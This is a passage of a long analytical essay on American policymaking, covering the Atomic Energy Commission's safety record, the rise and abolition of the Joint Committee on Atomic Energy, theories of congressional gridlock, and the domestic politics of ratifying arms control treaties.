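The AEC had trouble keeping up as reactor orders increased. Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965, twenty in 1966 and thirty-one in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about half while its caseload grew by about 600 percent, leaving each person with nearly five times as much work. The reactors were also getting much bigger. By the time Oyster Creek in New Jersey, ordered in 1963, began operating in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors, so it was approving designs well beyond any that utilities had operated.

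The AEC had counted on the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, to hold in the radioactivity whatever else went wrong, but larger reactors made this less certain. In 1966 the AEC's outside experts warned that the core of a large reactor might melt through the floor. A task force concluded the next year that containment could fail if the emergency cooling system did not work. Public safety therefore depended on cooling systems that engineers had hardly tested. The AEC nevertheless moved money from research on these systems to the fast breeder reactor, its favorite project.

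In late 1970 and early 1971 engineers in Idaho finally ran some small tests, using a nine-inch, electrically heated core in place of a real twelve-foot one. About 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. No one had predicted this result, so it cast doubt on the calculations behind every license. It did not prove that real systems would fail, because the model differed from a working reactor in many ways. The AEC tried to keep the results quiet. Walker and Wellock report that it even withheld information from the joint committee, which had a legal right to be "fully and currently informed."

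The AEC did care about safety. It required backup equipment and assumed bad conditions when it reviewed designs. In 1968, most plants released less than 3 percent of the radioactivity the AEC allowed in liquids and less than 1 percent of what it allowed in gases. When about half the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, the containment held. The rules were probably better than the AEC's fiercest critics believed, but the people responsible for them also had a reactor program to protect, and they did not look hard enough for reasons to slow it down.

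Some of this had little to do with parties. Engineers in 1956 did not know how a large reactor would behave, and fierce opposition would not have changed that. But an opposition might have asked why the money for cooling tests kept going to the breeder reactor.

### How the policy monopoly broke down

Political scientists call an arrangement like this a policy monopoly, in which a small, closed group of officials, legislators and firms controls both policy on a subject and the way people describe it. In *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems* (1991), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones used civilian nuclear power as their test case to study how such a secure arrangement could collapse so quickly.

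Baumgartner and Jones used long runs of public records to study atomic energy. *Studying Policy Dynamics*, by Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson, explains that the project tracked press attention through the *Readers' Guide to Periodical Literature*, an index of magazine articles, and congressional attention through records of hearings. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for Baumgartner and Jones's book on the subject, also lists coverage in the *New York Times*, a directory of associations, stock indices and data on regulation. They coded this material and plotted it over several decades, without complicated statistics. Readers can use the plots to check whether the press turned against reactors before or after new congressional committees became interested, and whether regulation tightened at about the same time.

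In their explanation, a policy's image and its venue, the body with the power to decide, reinforce each other. The image of reactors changed from cheap electricity and progress in 1955 to danger two decades later. Enthusiasm for a new technology leads governments to set up friendly venues, which can survive for decades after the enthusiasm has gone. When the image worsens, opponents take their case to a court, a state government or another committee. A hostile hearing there produces more bad publicity, which encourages more officials to get involved. Jones, Baumgartner and Talbert (1993), in *The Destruction of Issue Monopolies in Congress*, followed several issues through congressional hearings and found that particular committees were significantly biased in how they treated an issue. That would explain why exclusive jurisdiction mattered so much to the nuclear industry.

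Events around 1970 fit this account well. In 1969 Minnesota ordered a new plant to keep its radioactive releases to about 3 percent of what the AEC permitted. That autumn two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, argued that the permitted dose would cause thousands of cancers a year if the whole population received it. Most radiation specialists thought them badly wrong, but in 1971 the AEC proposed cutting permitted releases by a factor of about a hundred. That July, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal court ruled that the AEC had made "a mockery" of a new law on environmental reviews. The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, chose not to appeal and told the industry to fight its own political battles.

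More recent measurements support the same timing. *Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022) finds that the regulatory burden began to rise around 1970, as requirements multiplied and licenses took longer to obtain. From the 1970s, ideologically liberal states were also more likely to intervene in licensing, and licenses took longer where a state intervened. Cohen (1979) studied plants licensed between 1967 and 1978 in *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants* and concluded that public participation had a major effect on licensing and costs. She blamed the regulators' inability to settle how much risk was acceptable. The Heritage Foundation's *Competitive Nuclear Energy Investment*, which is strongly pro-nuclear, reports that opponents challenged 73 percent of the license applications filed from 1970 to 1972.

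None of this quite shows that a worse image caused tougher regulation. The average review of a construction permit had already lengthened from about a year in 1965 to over eighteen months in 1970, which Walker and Wellock attribute to overworked staff and to larger, more complicated reactors. Even without critics, regulators would have had to respond to the cooling tests. Americans were also losing trust in government generally because of the Vietnam War. Most likely, regulation became tougher because critics had real technical problems to point to and new venues in which to raise them.

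The mistakes came out without either party having to lead the opposition, which is a difficulty for the argument that the parties are too alike. Scientists, environmental groups, state officials and judges did most to expose them. But this took about fifteen years from the 1954 Act, and utilities had ordered 72 reactors between 1965 and 1968 alone. Agreement between the parties seems to have delayed the correction without preventing it.

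### The split of 1974 and the end of the committee

By the early 1970s critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse because it both promoted and regulated reactors. They wanted a separate agency for each job. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing and, he hoped, do it faster. In the autumn of 1974 his successor, Gerald Ford, signed a law that abolished the AEC and transferred its research and development to the Energy Research and Development Administration and its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The reform had a kind of cross-party support, since people who wanted more reactors and people who wanted fewer both backed it, for opposite reasons.

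The joint committee lasted a little longer. Green and Rosenthal had noticed that Congress almost always followed the committee when its members were united, but they were now divided. Some wanted it to cover energy in general, and a few had begun to worry about safety. Dixy Lee Ray, who took over the AEC in 1973, reorganized the staff without the committee's consent, and its members could not agree on whether to be angry with her. Symington, one of the newer members, said he was shocked at how close the committee was to the AEC and the military.

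Other committees then gained a role in overseeing atomic energy. In October 1974 the House assigned its Interior Committee to review civilian nuclear energy, including waste. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the joint committee a "huckster" for the industry, and activists in both parties complained that it listened only to the nuclear lobby. House Democrats stripped the committee of its powers in January 1977, and Congress formally abolished it that August. According to a *New York Times* report quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the January decision was a sign that liberals were determined to slow nuclear power. By then a party difference was visible, and it grew in the following years.

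### The case for the committee, and an attempt to copy it

The committee's admirers have a good case. It took part in decisions while they were still open, whereas Congress often finds out what an agency has done too late to change it. Its members could serve without giving up another committee seat, so many stayed for years and came to know the subject. Green and Rosenthal thought it was probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress. They were almost certain that without it the United States would have invested substantially less in atomic energy and had less advanced technology. Others credited it with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb and with saving the first nuclear submarine from a hostile Navy leadership.

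These achievements, however, were in getting things built. The committee's best work as a check on danger was Anderson's 1957 reforms, which it produced during its worst quarrel with the executive. Green and Rosenthal themselves observed that Congress had fewer alternatives when one committee presented both chambers with one bill, and found that the committee and the executive settled many important questions by private negotiation, without public debate. A powerful overseer strengthens rules only if its members want to, and this committee's members mostly wanted more reactors.

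People have nevertheless continued to propose copying the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and some now want a similar committee for AI. The best-known attempt came in July 2004, when the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional". It recommended either a joint intelligence committee on the atomic model or a single committee in each chamber with the power to both authorize and fund programs. Senators John McCain, a Republican, and Joseph Lieberman, a Democrat, introduced a bill to require one or the other. The Senate reorganized its committees that October without creating a joint one, and neither chamber's intelligence reform bill included the idea.

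The Congressional Research Service doubted that a copy of the committee would work the way the original had. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1983 that Congress could not overturn executive decisions with the kind of veto the committee had used. Most members of Congress had deferred to the committee because they knew or cared little about reactors, but many had strong views on terrorism. In its thirty years, the committee had also never had to work while different parties controlled the House and Senate. Copying its legal language would not be enough either. Since the 1970s, the same words had entitled the House and Senate intelligence committees to be kept "fully and currently informed", yet the 9/11 Commission found their oversight very poor.

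## The argument that the parties are too divided

For most of its life, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could send a reactor bill to the floor and expect votes from both parties. Few committees can count on that now, and many people think this is why the United States is slow to regulate new dangers. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Strong rules need votes from both parties, because one party rarely has enough to pass them alone.
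2. Polarization has emptied the middle of Congress, where those votes used to come from.
3. Elections are so close that each party gains by denying the other a success.
4. So existing policy survives even when most voters want to change it.

Anyone can check the first claim by counting seats. The claims about polarization and close elections are harder to test, and political scientists have argued about them for decades.

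### What 56 seats can do

The November 2026 election is a good example, because Democrats did about as well as they could have hoped. The last Senate seat to change hands was in Alaska, where the Associated Press called the race for Mary Peltola on November 17. *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (Hanson, 2026) puts the party's total at 56, including two senators who only caucus with it. NBC News expects 259 Democrats in the House, according to *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* (Stevenson, 2026). These totals leave the party four votes short of ending Senate debate, and eleven senators and 31 representatives short of overriding a veto.

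In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), Krehbiel built a theory of lawmaking on thresholds like these. He argued that a bill's fate depends much more on the vote that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto than on the vote that makes a simple majority. His model places every legislator and the president on a line and assumes that each prefers the bill or the existing law, whichever is closer to their own position.

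Suppose the line measures how strictly the government regulates a technology, from 0 for no rules to 100 for a ban. Existing law is at 20 and the president wants 10. When senators are ranked from strictest to laxest, the 56 Democrats come first. The 51st senator wants 62, the 60th wants 36 and the 67th wants 32. For simplicity, suppose the House looks much the same.

A majority would like a law at about 62. The senator at 36 finds existing law 16 points too lax, so she will accept a bill up to 16 points too strict, which means 52 at most. If the president were willing to sign, that would be the limit. But this president vetoes anything stricter than 20, so the bill also has to win the senator at 32, who will go no higher than 44. If existing law were at 35 instead, that senator would already think it slightly too strict and would vote to uphold the veto. Nothing would pass, even though at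 least 56 senators wanted something tougher. (For a treaty, the 67th senator is pivotal even when the president is in favor.)

Loosening the rules is difficult too, because the 41 strictest senators can filibuster. If the 41st strictest wants 66, nobody can change a law between 32 and 66. Political scientists call this range the gridlock interval. In a less polarized Senate, where the 67th senator wanted 45 and the 41st wanted 55, the interval would be only ten points wide. Polarization can therefore cause gridlock without any change in voting rules or in the number of seats each party holds.

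The model also implies that a new technology nobody regulates may be easier to legislate on than one with half-adequate rules. If there were no rules at all, the senator at 32 would accept anything up to 64, and the majority could pass exactly the law it wanted over the president's veto. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture on Krehbiel makes the general point that a moderate existing policy is hard to shift, while policy often swings dramatically when it does move. This works only if the pivotal opponents want some regulation, because if the 67th senator wanted none, no bill could survive the veto.

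Sarah Binder, a political scientist who studies gridlock, told Stevenson that few senators in the new Senate are near the center. As a result, she said, a bill rewritten to win four Republicans might win a dozen or more. In the example, a bill at 52 wins four Republicans and a bill at 44 wins eleven. The move from 52 to 44 is small compared with the distance from 62. Anyone who can get past the filibuster may therefore be closer to overriding the veto than they appear, though with a much milder bill.

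George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) applies similar reasoning to other political systems. A veto player is any person, party or chamber whose agreement is needed to change policy. In a coalition government of two parties on the same scale, one wanting 30 and the other 70, both would agree to tighten a law at 10. They could not agree to change a law at 50, because any change would move it further from what one of them wants. Adding a third party at 55 makes no difference, because it lies between the other two, but adding one at 10 means the coalition cannot change any law between 10 and 70. The number of veto players therefore matters less than how far apart they are, and a parliamentary coalition can be as deadlocked as Congress.

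### Measuring gridlock

In *Polarized We Govern?*, Binder (2014) tried to measure how often Congress fails to deal with a problem. She listed the issues discussed in the *New York Times*'s unsigned editorials and counted an issue as salient if it appeared in at least four editorials during a two-year Congress. She then checked whether Congress and the president had acted on it. If 40 issues were salient and 28 were still unresolved when that Congress ended, the gridlock score would be 70 percent.

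By this measure, deadlock rose from 1947 to 2012. The score for 2011 and 2012 was 71 percent, tied with the last two years of Bill Clinton's presidency for the highest. The previous Congress, in which Democrats controlled both chambers and briefly had sixty senators, scored nearly thirty points lower, though it left climate change and gun control unresolved. Deadlock was more common when the parties were further apart and when the House and Senate disagreed.

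A shock can break legislative deadlock. In 2001 and 2002 Congress left only 34 percent of salient issues unresolved. Eight of the 35 issues came directly from the September 11 attacks, and Congress acted on all eight. It deadlocked on almost half of the rest. This offers some encouragement to people who expect an accident to produce strict rules for a technology, but the cooperation did not spread to other subjects.

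The measure has two weaknesses, one that overstates the stalemate and one that understates it. The newspaper's editors chose the agenda, and they tend to favor government action, so some of the "failures" are proposals that most legislators opposed. But Binder was also generous about what counted as success. She scored highway funding as resolved when Congress passed a two-year bill instead of the usual six-year one because it couldn't agree on how to pay for more. For this reason, she thinks the 71 percent probably understates the stalemate.

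*Divided We Govern* (1991), by David Mayhew of Yale, is the best-known reply to people who worry about gridlock. It suggested that divided control made hardly any difference to how many important laws Congress passed. Mayhew listed the important laws passed between 1947 and 1990, using journalists' end-of-session reviews and the later judgments of policy specialists. Congress passed an average of 13 when one party controlled the presidency and both chambers, and 12 when control was divided, according to Time's *Will a Divided Congress Mean Gridlock?*

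Mayhew's finding is strong evidence against blaming divided control but weaker evidence against blaming polarization, because the parties overlapped a good deal during most of the years he studied and a president could find allies on the other side. Mayhew also counted the laws that passed without comparing them with the problems that needed attention, a comparison Binder tried to make.

Later work found that divided control does hinder lawmaking, mainly for the most important laws. *Divided government and the legislative productivity of congress, 1945-94* sorted all 17,663 public laws of that period into four classes of importance. Divided control reduced landmark laws by about 30 percent, had no real effect on laws one step below and increased the number of trivial ones. Benjamin Schneer, whose research the Niskanen Center describes, also finds a reduction in landmark laws, but only of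 a few each term. A licensing system for a dangerous technology would probably count as a landmark law, the class that divided control reduces.

Kousser (2010), in *Does Partisan Polarization Lead to Policy Gridlock in California?*, looked at the major issues that state leaders failed to resolve in the first year of each governor's term from 1931 to 2004. Divided control greatly increased gridlock, while polarization had no direct effect. In Congress, however, Binder's updated figures show a clear effect of polarization and only a weak effect of divided control. The difference may arise because most bills in California need only a simple majority, so a lack of moderates matters little when the governor's party can pass a bill alone.

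### Why the minority refuses

Frances Lee's explanation for gridlock depends less on what legislators believe. For decades after 1932, Republicans saw little chance of taking control of Congress from the Democrats. A minority party with no prospect of power does best by bargaining for some of what it wants in each bill. The Republicans' prospects changed in 1980, when they unexpectedly won the Senate. Binder, citing Lee, notes that the average margin of control in Congress since then has been half what it was between 1933 and 1980.

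In a 2016 summary of her book *Insecure Majorities*, Frances E. Lee says that Republicans and Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee had long written their bills together. Younger Republicans, who now thought they could win the House, saw this cooperation as a problem, because voters had no reason to replace the Democrats if both parties supported the same bills. They forced votes on across-the-board spending cuts to show a difference, while senior Republicans begged them to stop. Lee told the Los Angeles Review of Books that a minority party expecting to win soon has little reason to settle, since it hopes to dictate the terms itself.

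Washington Monthly's *Why Does Congress Do So Little* (2017), a review of the book, reports that Lee found that Democrats and Republicans behaved the same way in the minority, and that moderates were not much more likely than others to work with the other side. If she is right, electing more moderates would help less than Krehbiel's model implies.

Lee's account is also a better explanation than polarization of why popular bills fail. The political scientist Daniel Butler and a co-author argue that a party may block a proposal merely because the other party made it, to deny its opponents credit for a popular achievement. The more popular a safety rule is, the more it helps the party that passes it, and the more reason the other party has to block it. In 2013, for example, a bill to extend background checks on gun buyers failed in the Senate with 54 of the 60 votes it needed, although surveys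 showed that the great majority of Americans supported it.

With AI bills stalled in Congress, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat from Colorado, urged his party's leaders to make AI safety one of three priorities for the new majority. In the letter, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), he wrote that this would help position Democrats as "the party Americans trust". This may be good electoral strategy, but on Lee's account it also gives Republicans a reason to vote no. A Senate majority of 56 is large by recent standards, but both parties can still hope to win the presidency in 2028, so neither has much reason to settle now.

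### Most laws still have votes from both parties

Lee also produced some of the best evidence that the parties still cooperate. In *Non-Party Government* (2019), Curry and Lee examined votes on bills that became law between 1973 and 2016. In every Congress, on average, more than 71 percent of the House minority voted for new laws when the House first passed them. For the landmark laws on Mayhew's list, the average was 66 percent. Neither figure showed a clear decline as the parties moved apart. Curry and Lee expanded the argument in their book *The Limits of Party* (2020).

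They also asked whether majorities get what they want. From leaders' opening speeches, reserved bill numbers and press coverage, they identified 254 priorities of congressional majorities between 1985 and 2016. The majority got nothing on 49 percent of them and most of what it wanted on only 20 percent. Only ten of these successes, or 4 percent of all the priorities, came over the opposition of most of the minority and without the support of any of its top leaders. Nine of those ten came when one party controlled Congress and the presidency.

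This shows convincingly that, contrary to what many people assume, polarized parties have not started to govern alone. But it is a weaker reply to the argument about gridlock than it first appears, because a bill that fails for lack of minority votes never enters the data on laws. Suppose Congress passed 60 of 100 bills in one decade and 20 of 100 in another, and every bill that passed had equally wide support. Average minority support for the laws would be the same in both decades. Curry and Lee's list of priorities does include failures, and the failure rate rises over time, with the worst results in the 2010s.

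Their work therefore supports the argument's first claim, that a new law usually needs votes from both parties, but undermines the idea that those votes are no longer available.

### The "Secret Congress"

Some issues may escape the deadlock because they get little public attention. Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias called this "Secret Congress" in the newsletter Slow Boring (2021). They argue that a legislator who helps pass a high-profile bill gives the other party's president a win and risks a primary challenge, while a vote for a bill hardly anyone has heard of has neither effect. They point to a rewrite of federal school policy, a crackdown on money laundering, a ban on plastic microbeads in cosmetics and a cut in hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigeration. All became law with support from both parties while famous bills on guns and immigration failed.

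They therefore advise that campaigners who lack the votes to overpower the opposition should keep party labels off their issue, hope that the president stays away from it, and spend their time educating congressional staff rather than organizing loud public campaigns.

The list of examples is somewhat skewed toward bills that passed, since a newsletter is less likely to find bills that failed unnoticed. In Binder's data, the more obscure issues fared worse. Congress failed to resolve about 54 percent of the issues that received a single editorial, compared with 43 percent of those that received five or more. The difference is not statistically reliable, and Binder suspects that many of the obscure issues had no champions. Even so, obscurity seems to remove the pressure to pass a bill as well as the reasons to block it.

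Bipartisan agreement may also be the cause of low press attention rather than the result, because a bill that both parties like makes a dull news story. Brown Political Review's *The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship* raises this objection and points out that the infrastructure law of 2021 won votes from both parties in the Senate under heavy press coverage. The thesis is probably right that turning an issue into a test of party loyalty makes a deal harder, but that is a narrower claim than saying that attention itself makes a deal harder.

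### Strong rules or merely agreeable ones

A law with wide support can still be weak. The hydrofluorocarbon law does well on the tests of strong governance, because it sets a falling legal limit on production and imports and directly targets the gases that do the harm. Manufacturers had substitutes to sell, which made the law much easier to support. The microbead ban is binding too, but it covers only products that people rinse off, such as face scrubs and toothpaste, and most of the plastic particles in rivers come from other sources.

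Krehbiel's model may explain why such compromises are common. A bill has to satisfy the most reluctant supporter whose vote it needs, and adambrown.info's summary of the theory concludes that most successful changes will be incremental. Because the model places bills on a single scale, it cannot show which part of a bill is weakened. A sponsor who needs four more votes can offer an exemption, a smaller inspection budget or a later starting date, and still announce that the bill passed. Counting laws would not distinguish the weakened bill from the original.

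Another drawback of quiet bargaining is that when a rule would be expensive for an industry, its companies will follow the issue even if voters don't, which is the imbalance Schattschneider described. Atomic energy policy in the 1950s was in some ways an early Secret Congress, and it put development before safety. Low attention therefore helps campaigners most when the affected companies can accept the rule. Otherwise, campaigners probably need some public pressure, even though it makes the issue more partisan.

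### Gridlock also protects strict rules

The obstacles that make a strict rule hard to pass also protect it once it is law. If the existing law in the earlier example were at 60, and a party that wanted 20 won the presidency and 56 Senate seats, that party would still need four votes from its opponents to end debate on a repeal. Even when a majority can avoid the filibuster, its members may not agree. In 2017 Republicans tried and failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, through budget reconciliation. Curry and Lee cite this failure as evidence of how little a party can do alone.

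The protection is much weaker for the detailed rules that agencies write under a statute. Stevenson explains that the Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets a simple majority of the Senate overturn certain agency rules. If the House agrees and the president signs, the rule no longer has effect, and the agency cannot issue another in "substantially the same form" without new authority from Congress. A party that wins both chambers and the presidency can therefore remove a recent safety standard with 51 Senate votes, while repealing the statute behind it would take 60. Campaigners who expect to lose power have good reason to get the important limits written into the statute itself.

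That choice causes problems when the technology changes quickly. If the hypothetical law on DNA printers were an American statute, gridlock might keep its fifty-kilogram threshold in place for decades after sellers had switched to lighter machines.

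## Arms control treaties and the price of cross-party support

Gridlock makes an American statute hard to repeal, but it does little to protect an arms control treaty. A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting, and presidents have later withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. Neither party has held two thirds of the seats since 1967, so presidents have needed votes from both parties. Democratic presidents in particular have often won those votes by agreeing to new weapons.

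### Votes by party

| Treaty | Subject | Signed under | Senate vote | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Kennedy (D) | 1963: 80–19 | 83% | 76% |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Spread of nuclear weapons to more countries | Johnson (D) | 1969: 83–15 | 88% | 80% |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Missile defenses | Nixon (R) | 1972: 88–2 | 98% | 98% |
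| SALT II | Long-range missiles and bombers | Carter (D) | None; withdrawn in 1980 | – | – |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Ground-launched missiles of medium range | Reagan (R) | 1988: 93–5 | 98% | 91% |
| START I | Long-range weapons | George H. W. Bush (R) | 1992: 93–6 | 98% | 88% |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Ban on chemical weapons | George H. W. Bush (R) | 1997: 74–26 | 100% | 53% |
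| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | All nuclear tests | Clinton (D) | 1999: 48–51 | 100% | 7% |
| Moscow Treaty | Deployed long-range warheads | George W. Bush (R) | 2003: 95–0 | 100% | 100% |
| New START | Deployed long-range warheads | Obama (D) | 2010: 71–26 | 100% | 33% |

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, compiled most of these percentages, which exclude senators who did not vote yes or no. Their list has a few errors, according to Senate records. The Senate voted on the Non-Proliferation Treaty on March 13, 1969, not in 1970 (Voteview, *Key Vote 91st Congress > Senate > Vote 16*). All 58 members of the Democratic caucus, including two independents, voted for New START, as did 13 Republicans (Congressional Digest, *Senate Ratifies New START Treaty*, 2010).

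Until 1992, at least three quarters of each party supported every treaty in the table that came to a vote. Republican support then fell to 53 percent and later to 7 percent, and was only 33 percent in 2010. All three votes took place under Democratic presidents. Nobody voted against the Moscow Treaty when George W. Bush submitted it, which suggests that Republicans had not turned against arms control in general. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that the president's party matters. The Reagan and first Bush administrations had negotiated it, yet 26 Republicans opposed it when Bill Clinton asked for consent. This is not quite proof, since the Cold War had ended and the Republicans in the Senate had changed too.

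The table also makes the Senate look more agreeable than it was, because presidents seldom force a vote they expect to lose. According to Dannheisser (1999), in *Senate Rejection of Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved*, the 1999 defeat was the first time in the nuclear age that the Senate had rejected an arms control agreement. But Jimmy Carter had abandoned SALT II without a vote, and Clinton withdrew the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1996, shortly before the Senate was due to vote on it. Nixon signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests in 1974, but the Senate did not vote on it until sixteen years later, when it approved the treaty 98–0.

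Other proposals never became treaties. *Politics over Promise* (Miller, 1984) argues that domestic politics limited the achievements of arms control as much as Soviet obstinacy did. Nixon did not pursue a ban on missiles with multiple warheads, for example, partly because winning over the defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have demanded too much of him. Resistance could also come from a president's own party. In 1976 Gerald Ford put the nearly finished SALT II on hold while Ronald Reagan was challenging him for the Republican nomination.

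### Why it might take a Nixon

Richard Nixon had a long record as an anti-communist when he visited communist China in 1972. Many people concluded that only Nixon could have gone, because nobody would suspect him of being soft on communism. The general claim is that a hawk, a leader inclined to confrontation, can make peace with an enemy more easily than a dove, a leader inclined to compromise.

Several studies find that cooperation with a foreign rival wins more support at home when a hawk carries it out. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien, 2025) sets out the usual explanation. Leaders know more about the rival than voters do. A dove might propose a deal out of a general liking for deals, so voters learn little from the proposal. A hawk dislikes deals, so when a hawk proposes one, voters infer that the facts must favor it. Goldfien adds that the hawk's advantage applies mainly where leaders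 face elections. Mikhail Gorbachev and Egypt's Anwar Sadat were doves who were able to make peace with rivals partly because voters could not easily remove them.

Nixon's decision on biological weapons is a good example of the freedom hawks have to give up weapons. In November 1969 he renounced them and ordered the American stockpile destroyed, without a treaty or any Soviet concession in return. But when Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, critics took it as proof that he was practicing "unilateral" arms control, though the military also had much more use for bombers than for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention followed Nixon's decision in 1972, and the Senate approved it unanimously two years later. The treaty is binding but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons program in violation of it.

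Doves have won Senate votes too, which is a problem for the Nixon thesis. Kreps and colleagues therefore ask what a dove has to concede to win them. They suggest that Hubert Humphrey could also have gone to China if he had beaten Nixon in 1968, but that he would have had to concede more. They call these extra concessions the ratification premium.

### How an endorsement can be bought and still mean something

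In their model, each politician judges military spending by the same formula:

value = share of resources left for civilian use + *w* × (own arms ÷ both sides' arms)

The weight *w* is how much the politician cares about strength relative to the rival, so hawks have a high *w* and doves a low one. Suppose a country spends 30 percent of its resources on arms and an equally rich rival spends 10 percent. A treaty would cut spending to 10 percent and 5 percent. That would free 20 percentage points of the country's resources for civilian use but reduce its share of the two countries' arms from 75 percent to 67 percent. If the rival cheated and made no cuts, the share would fall to 50 percent. The losses below are measured in the same points as the gain of 20.

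| Politician | *w* | Loss if the rival complies | Loss if the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish president | 0.6 | 5 | 15 |
| Pivotal senator | 2 | 17 | 50 |
| Hawkish specialist | 3 | 25 | 75 |

The president gains whether the rival complies or cheats, and so would sign in both cases. The president has intelligence about whether the rival will comply, but most senators do not, and they can't learn it from the signature. The pivotal senator gains about 3 points if the rival complies and loses 30 if it cheats, so she needs to be at least 90 percent sure of compliance before she votes yes. A president with her *w* would have signed only if the rival was going to comply, so she could have relied on the signature.

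A specialist, perhaps a member of the Armed Services Committee, knows what the president knows. Her endorsement would reassure the pivotal senator, because the specialist does not want to disarm while the rival cheats. But defense specialists tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues, and the treaty would leave this one 5 points worse off even if the rival complies. The president can negotiate smaller cuts that she would accept, risk a vote without her endorsement, or compensate her.

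In the model, a specialist's endorsement can persuade other senators even when she is compensated for it, because they can see how much she received. She will accept 5 points of compensation if she expects the rival to comply, but would want 55 if she expected it to cheat. In the formal proofs, Kreps and colleagues show that the pivotal senator can safely vote yes when the specialist has endorsed the treaty for little compensation, and should vote no when the compensation is large enough to have won her endorsement even if she expected the rival to cheat.

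To win votes from the other party, supporters of an arms control treaty usually offer military spending that the treaty does not cover, such as a new bomber when the treaty limits missiles. Kreps and colleagues think a favor unrelated to defense, such as a highway, would look unseemly and would undermine the defense specialist's claim that the country will still be safe. More weapons of another kind support that claim, but they also mean that a dove's treaty may reduce total military effort by much less than its headline figures.

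Party competition increases what the president must offer for support. If the specialist belongs to the other party and values a defeat for the president at 10 points, she will want 15 points or 65 for her support. If the pivotal senator values such a defeat at even 5 points, this treaty fails no matter how honest the rival is, and the president has to accept shallower cuts. An observer cannot tell partisan motives from hawkish ones, because a mild hawk who wants the president defeated votes exactly as a stronger hawk would.

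The model assumes that specialists know whether the rival will comply and that the treaty and the payment take effect together, but neither is certain in practice.

### What Nixon and Carter paid

Kreps and colleagues test the idea on two pairs of agreements, each with one Republican and one Democratic president. The first pair is SALT I, which Nixon signed in 1972, and SALT II, which Carter signed in 1979.

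Nixon made concessions. The Joint Chiefs wanted new weapons in return for their support, and he agreed to the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. But his adviser Henry Kissinger later said these were things the administration was "determined to do anyway". Nixon also supported an amendment by Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, which called for equal limits in any later treaty. Kissinger's deputy observed during the summit that the Republican right had nowhere else to go.

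Carter had a much harder time winning support for SALT II, which Jackson compared to the appeasement of Hitler. White House staff expected the Republican leader, Howard Baker, to "make the Administration pay a huge and well-publicized price", but Baker came out against the treaty. That left Carter to win over Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia whom other senators trusted on military matters. Nunn wanted the defense budget to grow by at least 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while Carter had asked for 3 percent. On December 12, 1979, after months of resistance, Carter announced an increase of about 4 percent. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and he gave up on the vote. The political scientist Dan Caldwell thinks the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted in August.

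This fits the theory fairly well, though not perfectly. The model attributes concessions to an endorser more hawkish than the pivotal senator, but Nunn's overall voting record put him slightly to that senator's left. That record may understate how hawkish he was on defense. The Soviet Union also behaved very differently in 1979 than in 1972, which would have hurt any president's treaty.

### The safeguards of 1963

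John Kennedy paid a premium before anyone had a name for it. He wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but Miller reports that he could not persuade the Joint Chiefs and did not believe the Senate would consent without them. He settled for a treaty that still allowed tests underground. Even then the chiefs attached four conditions, which became known as safeguards:

- an active program of underground testing
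- well-funded weapons laboratories
- readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere
- better means of detecting Soviet violations

Kennedy accepted them and confirmed his commitments in a letter to the Senate's leaders. Jackson's endorsement was crucial, according to Kreps and colleagues.

The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty 16–1, although Time reported that several senators who voted for it in committee reserved the right to change their minds. The full Senate rejected two proposals, either of which could have wrecked the treaty. Barry Goldwater's proposal to make it depend on an inspected Soviet withdrawal of nuclear weapons and military personnel from Cuba lost 17–75 (Voteview, *88th Congress > Senate > Vote 127*). John Tower's demand for on-site inspections lost 16–76.

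The treaty did well on most criteria for strong governance. It was binding, satellites and other instruments could detect violations, and it has lasted. But its aim was narrower than its supporters had hoped. It ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, and with them most of the radioactive fallout, but it hardly slowed weapons development. Kennedy had in effect won the votes for a public health measure by agreeing to continue the arms race. The United States carried out most of its thousand or so nuclear tests after 1963, all of them underground, as the first safeguard promised.

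### What New START cost

The second pair of agreements is closer in content. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited the United States and Russia to 1,700 to 2,200 deployed long-range warheads each by 2012. It had no inspections of its own, and the Democratic senator John Kerry called it "as flimsy a treaty" as the Senate had ever considered, but he voted for it. New START lowered the limit to 1,550 and set up new inspections, which gave sceptics somewhat more to examine. Kreps and colleagues still think that, based on its terms alone, it should have been about as easy to approve as the Moscow Treaty.

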